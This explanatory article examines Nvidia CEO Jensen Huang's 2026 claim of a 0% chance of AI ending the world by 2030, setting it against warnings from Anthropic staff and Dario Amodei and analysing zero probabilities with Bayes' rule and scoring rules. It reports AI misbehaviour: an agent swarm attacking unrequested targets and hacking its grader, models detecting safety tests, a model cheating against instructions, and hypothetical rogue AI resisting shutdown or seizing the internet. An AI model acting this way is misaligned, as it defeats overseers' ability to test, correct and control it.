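# Jensen Huang's claim that there is a 0% chance AI destroys the world by 2030

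## What Huang said, and when

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. CBS published an excerpt on 18 September and broadcast the interview on "Sunday Morning" on 20 September. Huang was responding to predictions, some from people in the AI industry, that AI could destroy humanity within a few years. He called such predictions irresponsible, urged companies to develop AI "as fast as we can", and argued that governments should apply existing laws before writing new ones for AI.

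Huang had dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse several times before, on podcasts and in the press, but usually without giving a number. Zero is also an unusual estimate. The day after the excerpt appeared, Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that the companies building the most advanced AI publish risk estimates and safety frameworks but do not use zero.

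### Huang and Nvidia

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has led it almost continuously since. In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a December 2025 event in Washington, his host recalled that Huang's mother was a schoolteacher and his father a petroleum engineer. Both Huang and the host had started out running restaurant dishwashing machines, Huang at a Denny's. Amid allegations about his private life, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before CBS News published *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang* on 16 November 2026. Nvidia had reinstated him by early December, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO*.

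Nvidia designs graphics processing units, or GPUs, which it first sold for drawing images in video games. Drawing an image means doing much the same simple calculation for millions of points, and a GPU splits that work among thousands of small processors that run at the same time. Modern AI uses the same kind of arithmetic. An AI model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train one, engineers feed it data, measure how far its output is from the output they want, adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the cycle a huge number of times. Most of the work in each cycle is multiplying large grids of numbers. Answering a user's question with the finished model takes more of the same multiplication, so AI companies need the chips for running their models as well as for training them.

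Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but Nvidia dominates the market (Kumar, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*). Demand for AI has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world, according to Hong's 2026 *Fortune* article *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, which has the fullest quotations from the CBS interview. Nvidia is a major supplier to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both pressed Washington to take the risks of advanced AI seriously. The Axios article *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* describes Huang as influential with the Trump administration. His opinion of AI risk can therefore affect policy, whether or not he is right.

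### The terms of the argument

In debates about AI catastrophe, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If people survived indefinitely under machines they could neither correct nor switch off, many writers would call that an existential catastrophe, though not extinction.

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the person counts as catastrophe, which varies a good deal, and the date by which it must happen. The same person can consistently give a very low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

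Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. The central fear is that one of these labs will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, and that people will then be unable to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more guarded version of this warning earlier in September 2026. He said that advances in AI could outpace efforts to understand and control it, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030* (2026).

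### The excerpt of 18 September

Jo Ling Kent, the senior business and technology correspondent at CBS News, interviewed Huang. The network's first article, updated on the Friday evening, was CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*, which emphasized his call for speed. In its summary, CBS described Huang as the head of the world's largest chipmaker and said he wanted technology companies to proceed despite industry leaders' warnings that they might need to pull back. It used nearly the same summary for its Evening News clip, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says we should go*. Bloomberg's Ian King also reported the remarks on the Friday, but put the zero in the headline, and most later coverage followed Bloomberg.

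Kumar quoted the sentence about 2030 with its opening words: "However it's characterised, 2030 is not going to be the end of the world". Huang gave the 0% figure immediately afterwards. "However it's characterised" suggests that Kent had just put some version of the prediction to Huang, and that Huang was rejecting every version of it. He did not say what would count as the end of the world.

Reporters also reworded the claim slightly. In the words that Kumar and Hong quoted, Huang spoke of 2030 itself and did not mention AI. The familiar version, that there is no chance of AI ending the world *by* 2030, comes from the coverage. That reading is fair, because the predictions in question concerned the years up to 2030, and it would be odd to rule out a catastrophe in 2030 but not in 2029. Still, Huang was replying in a television interview, not offering a worked-out forecast, and the published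 quotations include no calculation behind the figure.

In the same excerpt, Huang said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else," and immediately added that companies should never "ship products before they're ready" or deliver unsafe ones. Headlines generally had space for only the first statement, but the second qualifies it.

On the Saturday morning before the Sunday broadcast, IANS reported that Huang had questioned whether some of the warnings were motivated by politics, commercial interests or a desire for attention. The agency also reported his view that the industry should develop AI in a way that supported American prosperity without compromising the safety of its products.

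Early commentators had only part of the interview, and Dina warned on the Saturday that any shift in Huang's position was "being read from an excerpt". The same day, President Donald Trump announced that he would form an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and appoint an AI "czar". He had already rejected calls for more AI regulation that month, saying that existing criminal and civil law could deal with the concerns. By the time the full interview went out, Huang's position on new laws was close to the president's.

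### The broadcast of 20 September

Kent and her colleagues Emily Pandise and Aimee Picchi wrote CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, the article that accompanied the "Sunday Morning" interview. It shifted the emphasis from speed to the warnings themselves. According to its summary, Huang considered predictions that AI would destroy humanity in a few years irresponsible and not based on science.

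Hong, writing the next day, reported Huang's main statements, though not necessarily in the order he made them. Hong gave the 0% claim first, then reported that Huang said concerns about AI safety were legitimate, a concession that much of the coverage left out. "Legitimate" is Hong's paraphrase, but it fits the rest of what Huang said. He complained that the industry's dire public warnings had no grounding in "science", and that "scaring people is unnecessary". He wanted AI companies to put engineering resources into safety and into verification, which means checking that their systems do what they should.

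Huang treated unsafe AI products as a real possibility that engineers have a duty to prevent, but he treated the end of the world as a separate matter. Many of the people he was criticising reject that division. They regard extinction as the extreme case of the same engineering failure, in which a system does not do what its makers intended and is powerful enough to make the failure irreversible. Huang's published answers give no argument for separating the two.

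In Hong's account, Huang next turned to the people who gave the warnings, saying that claims about the end of the world were "stirring fear across America". He said it "makes no sense to me" that these particular people were making the claims, so he supposed that they had "ulterior reasons". He added, "It is irresponsible, and I don't know what their motives are." In Saturday's coverage, IANS had reported Huang as saying that an AI-triggered catastrophe was "senseless". If the agency was paraphrasing the same remark, as seems likely, it changed what the remark was about. In the longer quotation, Huang was referring to the behaviour of the people making the claims. The word "irresponsible" likewise seems to apply to frightening the public, and it is less clear that he meant it for anyone who privately estimates the risk at above zero.

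Hong quoted Huang speaking more carefully about speed than he does in the excerpt. Just after ruling out any compromise on safety, Huang said, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." This sets a limit, although Huang left it to the companies to judge where it lies. His phrase "irrespective of anyone else" had referred to competitors and critics.

The last group of statements was about law. Huang regards AI safety as a matter mainly for engineers and secondarily for regulators, and he wanted lawmakers to hold companies accountable under existing law before rushing to write rules specifically for AI. A few days earlier, at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, he had also opposed new AI-specific laws and described safety as each company's engineering responsibility. Speaking to CBS, he also accused the companies calling for new rules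 of really wanting to be "relieved of the laws we do have".

### Whether Huang named Anthropic

Huang named neither Anthropic nor OpenAI in his published remarks, though much of the coverage presented the interview as an attack on them. He spoke of "the people who are doing it", "they" and "somebody". Reporters added the names as context. Hong opened the *Fortune* article with Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, but did not attribute the names to Huang. Kumar connected the remarks with Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who had resigned earlier in the month, warning that some AI researchers thought the technology might threaten human life. CBS's own summaries of the excerpt referred only to worried industry leaders.

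Fox Business's coverage is a small example of how the names of OpenAI and Anthropic became attached to Huang's remarks. The visible headline of Revell (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, mentions no company except Nvidia. The page's title, which appears in browser tabs and search results, describes Huang as dismissing extinction warnings "from OpenAI, Anthropic". A reader who saw only the search result could easily conclude that Huang had singled out the two companies.

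Huang criticised unnamed leaders of the AI industry, and the press plausibly identified them as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He was describing people who run AI companies, warn the public about catastrophe and ask the government to act, and in September 2026 Amodei and Altman were the best-known people who fit that description. Huang had also been careful about names before. He made similar complaints in his July interview with Axios, which noted that he "didn't name either company". Both companies are large customers of his. It is unclear whether Kent named a company in her questions. If she did, it may have been clear in the interview whom Huang meant by "they", even though it isn't clear from the printed quotations.

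### His earlier statements

Huang had held this position for at least nine months by the time of the CBS interview, though he had not always put it so strongly. In December 2025 he appeared on the popular podcast of the American comedian Joe Rogan. Rogan asked about humans losing control of AI, rather than about extinction. He said he did not assume that AI would harm people, but feared that humans would no longer be the "apex species" on the planet. Huang replied: "I just think it's not going to happen. I just think it's extremely unlikely."

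In the headline of TweakTown's article about the exchange, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan*, Huang says that an AI doomsday is "never" going to happen, but the answer quoted in the article does not include that word. In that answer, Huang wavers between a flat prediction and a low probability, and "extremely unlikely" allows some chance. The answer also covers a wider event than the CBS statement does, since humans could lose control of AI and survive, and neither Rogan nor Huang attached a date to it. The two statements are compatible, because a person who thinks loss of control extremely unlikely at any time may well think the end of the world by 2030 even less likely. However, Huang claimed certainty only in his answer to Kent.

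Huang also told Rogan that he believed "completely" in the possibility of a machine that imitates human intelligence, takes in instructions, breaks problems down and solves them, and that he expected AI to generate 90% of the world's knowledge within two or three years. So his confidence has a different basis from that of sceptics who dismiss the danger because they regard current AI as a dead end.

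He was more doubtful about "god AI", a loose term for a system of almost unlimited ability, beyond even the usual idea of superintelligence. On another podcast, No Priors, he allowed that it might exist one day. *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*, from Tom's Hardware, paraphrased him as putting that day on a "biblical or galactic scale". This is the nearest thing in his earlier remarks to a reason for saying there is no risk by 2030. If such a machine is ages away, the next few years are safe, provided that only a godlike machine could end the world. Most people who warn about AI do not think a system would need godlike powers to cause a catastrophe, and some of the routes they describe, such as a human group using AI to make a biological weapon, would need much less. On the same podcast, Huang called the "doomer narrative" "extremely hurtful".

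He has also declined to give a number. An interviewer once asked him about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI could destroy humanity. TechSpot reported that Huang gave no direct answer but made clear that he did not accept the prevailing stories of apocalypse and expected a much less disruptive transition.

By July 2026 his language had hardened. He spoke to Axios for an hour in Fort Worth, Texas, at the opening of a new phase of a plant where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron makes AI systems for Nvidia. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", and used the same words for the idea that it would destroy half of American jobs. A person could easily believe the jobs prediction and reject the other, but Huang objected to both for the same reason. He argued that frightening workers and companies away from using AI was a greater danger than the ones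 predicted.

In the Axios interview, Huang also made most of the policy argument he later made to CBS. He wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" shape its decisions, to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and to avoid restricting AI because of scenarios that had not happened. He suggested that some companies hoped for regulations that would benefit them. When asked whether he feared the administration might overcorrect, he said yes.

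In the weeks before the CBS interview, Huang made a statement that fits less neatly into this progression. While he was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, Trump telephoned and told the audience that the controversy over AI was a "hoax". Huang did not use the word himself. According to Dina, he said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Dina saw two changes between that appearance and the CBS excerpt. Huang's summit advice that companies pace themselves was close to what advocates of a slower approach had been asking for, but in the CBS excerpt he spoke of going as fast as possible "irrespective of anyone else". He also went from saying that the predictions lacked scientific grounds, which is a claim about evidence, to giving a probability of zero.

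The first contrast looks weaker after the broadcast, because "not faster than we should" restores part of the condition Huang had set at the summit. The second holds up better, because someone who finds the evidence for a catastrophe poor can still put the chance at one in a thousand or decline to give a number, as Huang had done when Musk's number was under discussion.

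## The warnings he was answering

On 8 September 2026, ten days before CBS published its excerpt, the British researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In the third post, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Of the warnings in the news that month, this one comes closest to the prediction Huang rejected. It is unclear whether Huang had read it. By 13 September, people were sharing a quotation in which Huang supposedly called the thread "outlandish", but the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, could not find a primary source for it.

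### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast quantities of data. According to CTV News, he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two companies. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he stayed there four months, but TechSpot (2026) dated his move to July, which would make his stay about two months.

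CTech's *Gambling with our lives* has the fullest text of the thread. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He expected AI systems to soon be able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power. He also tried to explain why people who feared the technology kept building it. He thought many at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

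The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, which reprints a TIME interview, reports that he resigned over two general conclusions, that development was speeding up and that it was "not under control". He did not claim to have uncovered a secret. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to, because a company under pressure to race ends up skipping steps in its oversight. His most concrete observation was that models now routinely recognise when researchers are testing them. If a model behaves better when it knows it is in a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

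By paddo's count, the first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over similar concerns had drawn about 6 million views. paddo attributed the difference to replies from senior people still working at the AI companies, who said publicly that Coxon was right.

### The replies from his colleagues

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the same night. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed his reply. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

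TechSpot reported that Hubinger also said the risk from current models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then build even better ones.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on the oversight of AI models, said that human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen "in the next few years", and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Marks was posting in a personal capacity, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He also said that companies kept building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

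People outside Anthropic shared the concern. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky, and supported both voluntary slowing and binding rules. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Yet on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

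The replies are good evidence that the fear is sincere and that people close to the work share it, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Hubinger did not publish a calculation behind his 10%, and paddo, who was sympathetic to Coxon, called it "a belief, not a measurement".

### Which of the warnings concern 2030

Only Coxon's statement has a deadline around 2030, and in it he reports what other people believe. He plainly shared their fear, since he added that no other human activity was as dangerous, but he did not predict that the world would end by 2030 or give his own probability. "Could" is also a weak word, because someone can say that AI could kill everyone whether they put the chance at one in a hundred or one in two.

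Huang's answer still contradicts the belief that Coxon described, because "could" implies a chance above 0%. But even if Huang is right about 2030, Coxon could be right that AI developers, including his former colleagues, hold that belief.

Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, and more than half of it falls after 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a little over a 4% chance by the end of 2030, which would contradict Huang's zero. But Hubinger did not say how he spread the risk over the decade. He may well put most of it in the later years, since he thinks current models pose little danger and fears a kind of AI that does not yet exist. Huang's remark about 2030 does not address those years. The "next few years" in Marks's warning could end before or after 2030, and his "similarly bad outcomes" include more than extinction.

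These differences soon disappeared from the coverage. VandeHei and Allen began their article by saying all three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although they quoted Hubinger's actual words a few lines below. The summary at the top of paddo's post has the same mistake. VandeHei and Allen also told readers that nobody was describing AI as an imminent high-level threat, and that the warnings were about where rapid improvement might lead. By the time Kent interviewed Huang, a viewer could easily have believed that Anthropic's researchers had jointly predicted that the world would end in 2030.

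### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He began with the benefits he expected from AI, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He then wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He gave two reasons.

One warning was about recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

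The other was an incident that summer in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. According to Amodei, a swarm of the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thought that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have been catastrophic, and he said that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

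In his most alarming forecast, he worried that, within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) used the lower end of the range, so many readers first saw the claim as a takeover of the internet "as soon as six months from now".

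Counted from the date of the essay, the range runs from March to September 2027, well before 2030. But Amodei was describing a crippling economic disaster that people would survive, and he described what a swarm might be able to do without saying how likely it was to do it. Even if the botnet appeared on his schedule, Huang's claim could still be true.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

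He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers well enough for researchers to learn from them, and that an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

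The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo, who pointed out that they agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. In November, after Huang's interview, Amodei (2026) returned to the question in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and rejected the idea that AI development is a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought that people could make the risks "very small" by their choices, though never precisely zero. His view is therefore closer to Huang's than the headlines suggested. He too expects that things can go well, but only if the industry takes precautions that it has not yet taken.

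### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Most accounts describe two routes to catastrophe, one in which people lose control of AI and one in which they use it as a weapon. The most detailed account from the head of a frontier lab is *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published in January 2026. He started from what he called powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone for days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer.

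Loss of control begins with a fault in training. Engineers train a model on enormous amounts of material instead of writing its motives line by line, and they cannot be sure what tendencies it has picked up. Amodei compared the process to growing something rather than building it. The model might absorb the behaviour of rebellious machines from science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve extermination for what they do to animals. He also imagined a model concluding that it was inside a video game whose goal was to defeat everyone else.

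The developers would then have to miss the fault. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some safety tests as tests. When its researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it treated tests as real use, the model behaved worse. A capable system with bad aims might therefore pass every test and act on those aims only after release, when it had access to real computers, money and people.

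At that point the number and speed of the copies matter. They would have no bodies, but they could take over robots and vehicles, attack computer networks, or persuade and pay people to act for them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* adds that a rogue system might copy itself elsewhere and resist being shut down. Amodei doubted that well-behaved AI systems would always hold the bad ones in check, because companies train their models by similar methods and many models could share the same fault.

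Critics have objected that some of the experiments behind this story "entrap" the model by putting it in artificial situations where bad behaviour is the logical response. Amodei replied that ordinary training may contain the same traps without anyone noticing. In one experiment using Anthropic's real training environments, Claude cheated after researchers told it not to, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and then behaved destructively in other ways. Anthropic fixed that problem by changing the instructions. Amodei worried that there are probably many more traps, and that developers may discover some of them too late.

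Amodei did not accept the more pessimistic argument that a model trained to achieve many different goals will learn to seek power in general, because power is useful for almost any goal, and will eventually take it from humans. He thought its proponents mistook a vague conceptual argument for proof. They assumed that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a jumble of humanlike motives from their training text. He denied that misalignment was inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", and said that if people acted carefully "our odds are good".

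Misuse requires no fault in the AI. Amodei argued that few people have both the wish and the ability to commit mass killing. Someone skilled enough to make a biological weapon usually has years of training, a career and a great deal to lose. One exception was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but even that group did not manage to use a contagious agent. An AI model that could guide an untrained person through each stage of making a biological weapon would give the ability to people who now have only the wish. Amodei feared that one of them would eventually use it to kill millions.

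It is easier to see how either route could lead to a terrible disaster than to extinction. An event that killed millions would be among the worst in history, but nearly all of humanity would survive. In the loss-of-control route, machines that had taken power would still need a reason to kill everybody and a means of reaching them. Amodei offered possibilities for this stage but not a worked-out sequence. He saw this as a strength, since people can reasonably fear an intelligent, persistent and poorly controlled system without knowing what it would do. But every extra step takes time, which matters for a forecast about 2030. Axios cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

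### Objections from other critics

Others had criticized the warnings before Huang did. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had frightened the public without telling anyone what to do. Coxon had named no project to shut down and no executive who should resign, proposed no legislation, and produced no documents showing that managers had ignored a danger. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle on either company, since he had revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public.

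The complaint about evidence is fair, but the complaint that Coxon offered no remedy is only partly fair. In the same thread, he wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable, and that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He did not specify who would impose the ban, how long it would last or what would end it. Krietzberg's point is accurate, but it matters less because Coxon thought the race itself was dangerous even if each company kept to its own rules, and he was not alleging misconduct at Anthropic. Forlini also gave Coxon credit for leaving before his Anthropic shares vested and for making it easier for other researchers to speak.

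Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, directed his anger at the companies. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that "AI" was far too broad a name for what Hubinger feared. An agent is an ordinary computer program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, records the result and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. Newport thought the danger came from a small group of agents that have hacking tools and a model without its usual guardrails, and that run for days with few limits and no supervision. He argued that companies should stop building those, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could do so with almost no effect on their projected revenue. If he is right about revenue, that undercuts Marks's explanation that commercial pressure keeps the companies going.

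Newport's description fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and his remedy might well prevent a similar attack. It would do less about recursive self-improvement, because Newport considers coding agents safe, and Amodei had written in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up the development of its own successors. The remedy also would not stop someone from asking an obedient model for help with a weapon.

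Newport also doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are uneven and more limited than the companies' announcements suggest. Amodei's answer in the January essay was that AI had gone from struggling with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier to making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. He admitted that the trend might not continue.

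Newport is closer to Huang than to Hubinger on extinction, but he thought AI companies should be restrained even if AI couldn't end the world. He wanted them to stop work on the most dangerous agents, called a consumer boycott "a good start", and suggested that Congress might act next.

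## What a 0% chance of the end of the world means

Hong quotes Huang as telling CBS, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world," where "that" refers to the year 2030. Whether this claim is extreme or fairly ordinary depends on what he meant by "the end of the world," "2030" and "0%."

### What Huang could have meant

Huang most likely meant extinction by "the end of the world". CBS News framed his answer that way, and he had dismissed the same idea to Axios in July. But people also use the phrase for a collapse of society or a permanent loss of human control. If Huang meant to rule out all of these, a 0% chance is harder to defend, because the chance that at least one of them happens is at least as high as the chance of extinction alone.

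These events are easily mixed up, as a podcast interview showed three days after the broadcast. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* asked Huang about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. According to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*, Hinton had put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%. Huang replied that the 10% had no basis in science or research. In the quotations Scribner printed, Huang did not claim that the chance of collapse was 0%.

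The date is also ambiguous, though this matters less. Dina took Huang to mean the end of the decade. The start of 2030 was a little over three years after the broadcast, and the end of 2030 a little over four. If the annual risk were small and constant, the later deadline would make the total risk about 30% larger. The difference would be greater if AI became more dangerous as it became more capable.

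Huang's 0% could be a strict zero, meaning that AI cannot destroy the world by 2030. It could also be a small number he rounded down. Anything below 0.5% rounds to 0%, so in that case he might have meant 1 in 250 or 1 in a billion. Or he may have been speaking for emphasis, as people do when they say there is zero chance a friend will arrive on time.

Huang probably said 0% for emphasis, since he was speaking in a television interview. Taken literally, his sentence also rules out an asteroid strike, which he surely didn't mean to address. But many people will compare his 0% with other people's percentages, and a strict zero differs from even a very small percentage because no evidence could raise it.

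### Why zero is different from a very small number

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI will end the world by 2030, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Then researchers observe something alarming that is 100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. The odds become 100 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the probability to about 50%, and a third would raise it to about 99%.

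If the starting probability is zero, the odds are 0 to 1, and multiplying 0 by 100, or by a million, still gives 0. Someone who began at zero and followed the rule would still put the probability of the catastrophe at zero while it was happening.

The British statistician Dennis Lindley thought people should never start with a probability of zero, because no evidence could then change it. *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley, 1980) calls this "unreasonably rigid" and proposes an extra requirement that when a quantity can take only a limited number of values, none of them should get a probability of zero. Lindley named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (quoted in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*).

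Lindley illustrated the problem with a scientist who watches a long string of ones and zeros and is certain that each is equally likely, as with a fair coin. The first 100 digits are all zeros. The scientist still puts the chance that the next digit is a one at a half, because he gave zero probability to every other explanation. Lindley imagined a colleague calling this attitude "unscientific".

The rule has an exception for logic. Someone who has correctly calculated the millionth digit of pi may give the other nine digits a probability of zero. The exception doesn't cover the end of the world by 2030, because nobody can show that it would involve a contradiction. Huang also could not have reached a strict zero by looking at the evidence. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that moving from any probability above zero to zero would take infinitely strong evidence,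 so he would have had to assume zero from the beginning.

A strict zero would also make the dispute impossible to settle. Lindley pointed out that two scientists who disagree can move closer to agreement by finding an experiment whose result is much more likely under one view than the other. This works only if each gives the other's view some chance of being right. If Huang really gave extinction no chance, Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic could not design a test that would change his mind. Nor could a test change the mind of anyone completely sure that AI will kill everybody.

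Lindley did allow scientists to work with a simplified model that leaves out some possibilities, as long as they were ready to abandon it when the data surprised them. This may be the fairest way to understand Huang. In the Klein interview he described a surprise that would change what he wanted done, and he would not need such a plan if he thought catastrophe strictly impossible. According to *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account by 冷眸 (2026), he said that a laboratory would have to close if it found its experiments impossible to control, so that any AI it tested would escape and harm the world. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) likewise reported him as saying that companies should not release models they cannot control.

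These answers also suggest that his forecast relies on people stopping in time. That may be a sensible expectation, but it isn't certain. The chance of this kind of catastrophe is the chance that a dangerous system gets built, multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. The product is zero only if one of those chances is zero. Huang's promise that responsible companies would shut down lowers the chance that nobody stops such a system, but not to zero.

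### How forecasters score a zero

Scoring rules are formal ways of grading a probability once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. Two proper rules are in common use. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site GJOpen uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score.

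The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the worst is 1. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are negative, with no lower limit. The table shows both scores for four forecasts of the end of the world.

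| Forecast | Brier, world survives | Brier, world ends | Logarithmic, world survives | Logarithmic, world ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | −0.0001 | −9.2 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.941 | −0.03 | −3.5 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.3 |

If the world ends, forecasts of 0% and 0.01% get almost identical Brier scores. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0.01% gets a bad score, but a forecast of 0% gets an infinitely bad one, and no number of good forecasts on other questions can make up for it.

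Some statisticians think the Brier score penalizes forecasts of 0% too little. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) considered an event that happens one time in ten and showed that always forecasting 0% gets a better average Brier score than always forecasting 25%. Jewson called the 0% forecast "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens fairly often, whereas 25% is merely too high. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show more generally that a forecast of zero gets a better average Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability, as long as the true probability is below one half. So if the real chance of catastrophe by 2030 were 1%, Huang's 0% would on average get a better Brier score than a forecast of 3%.

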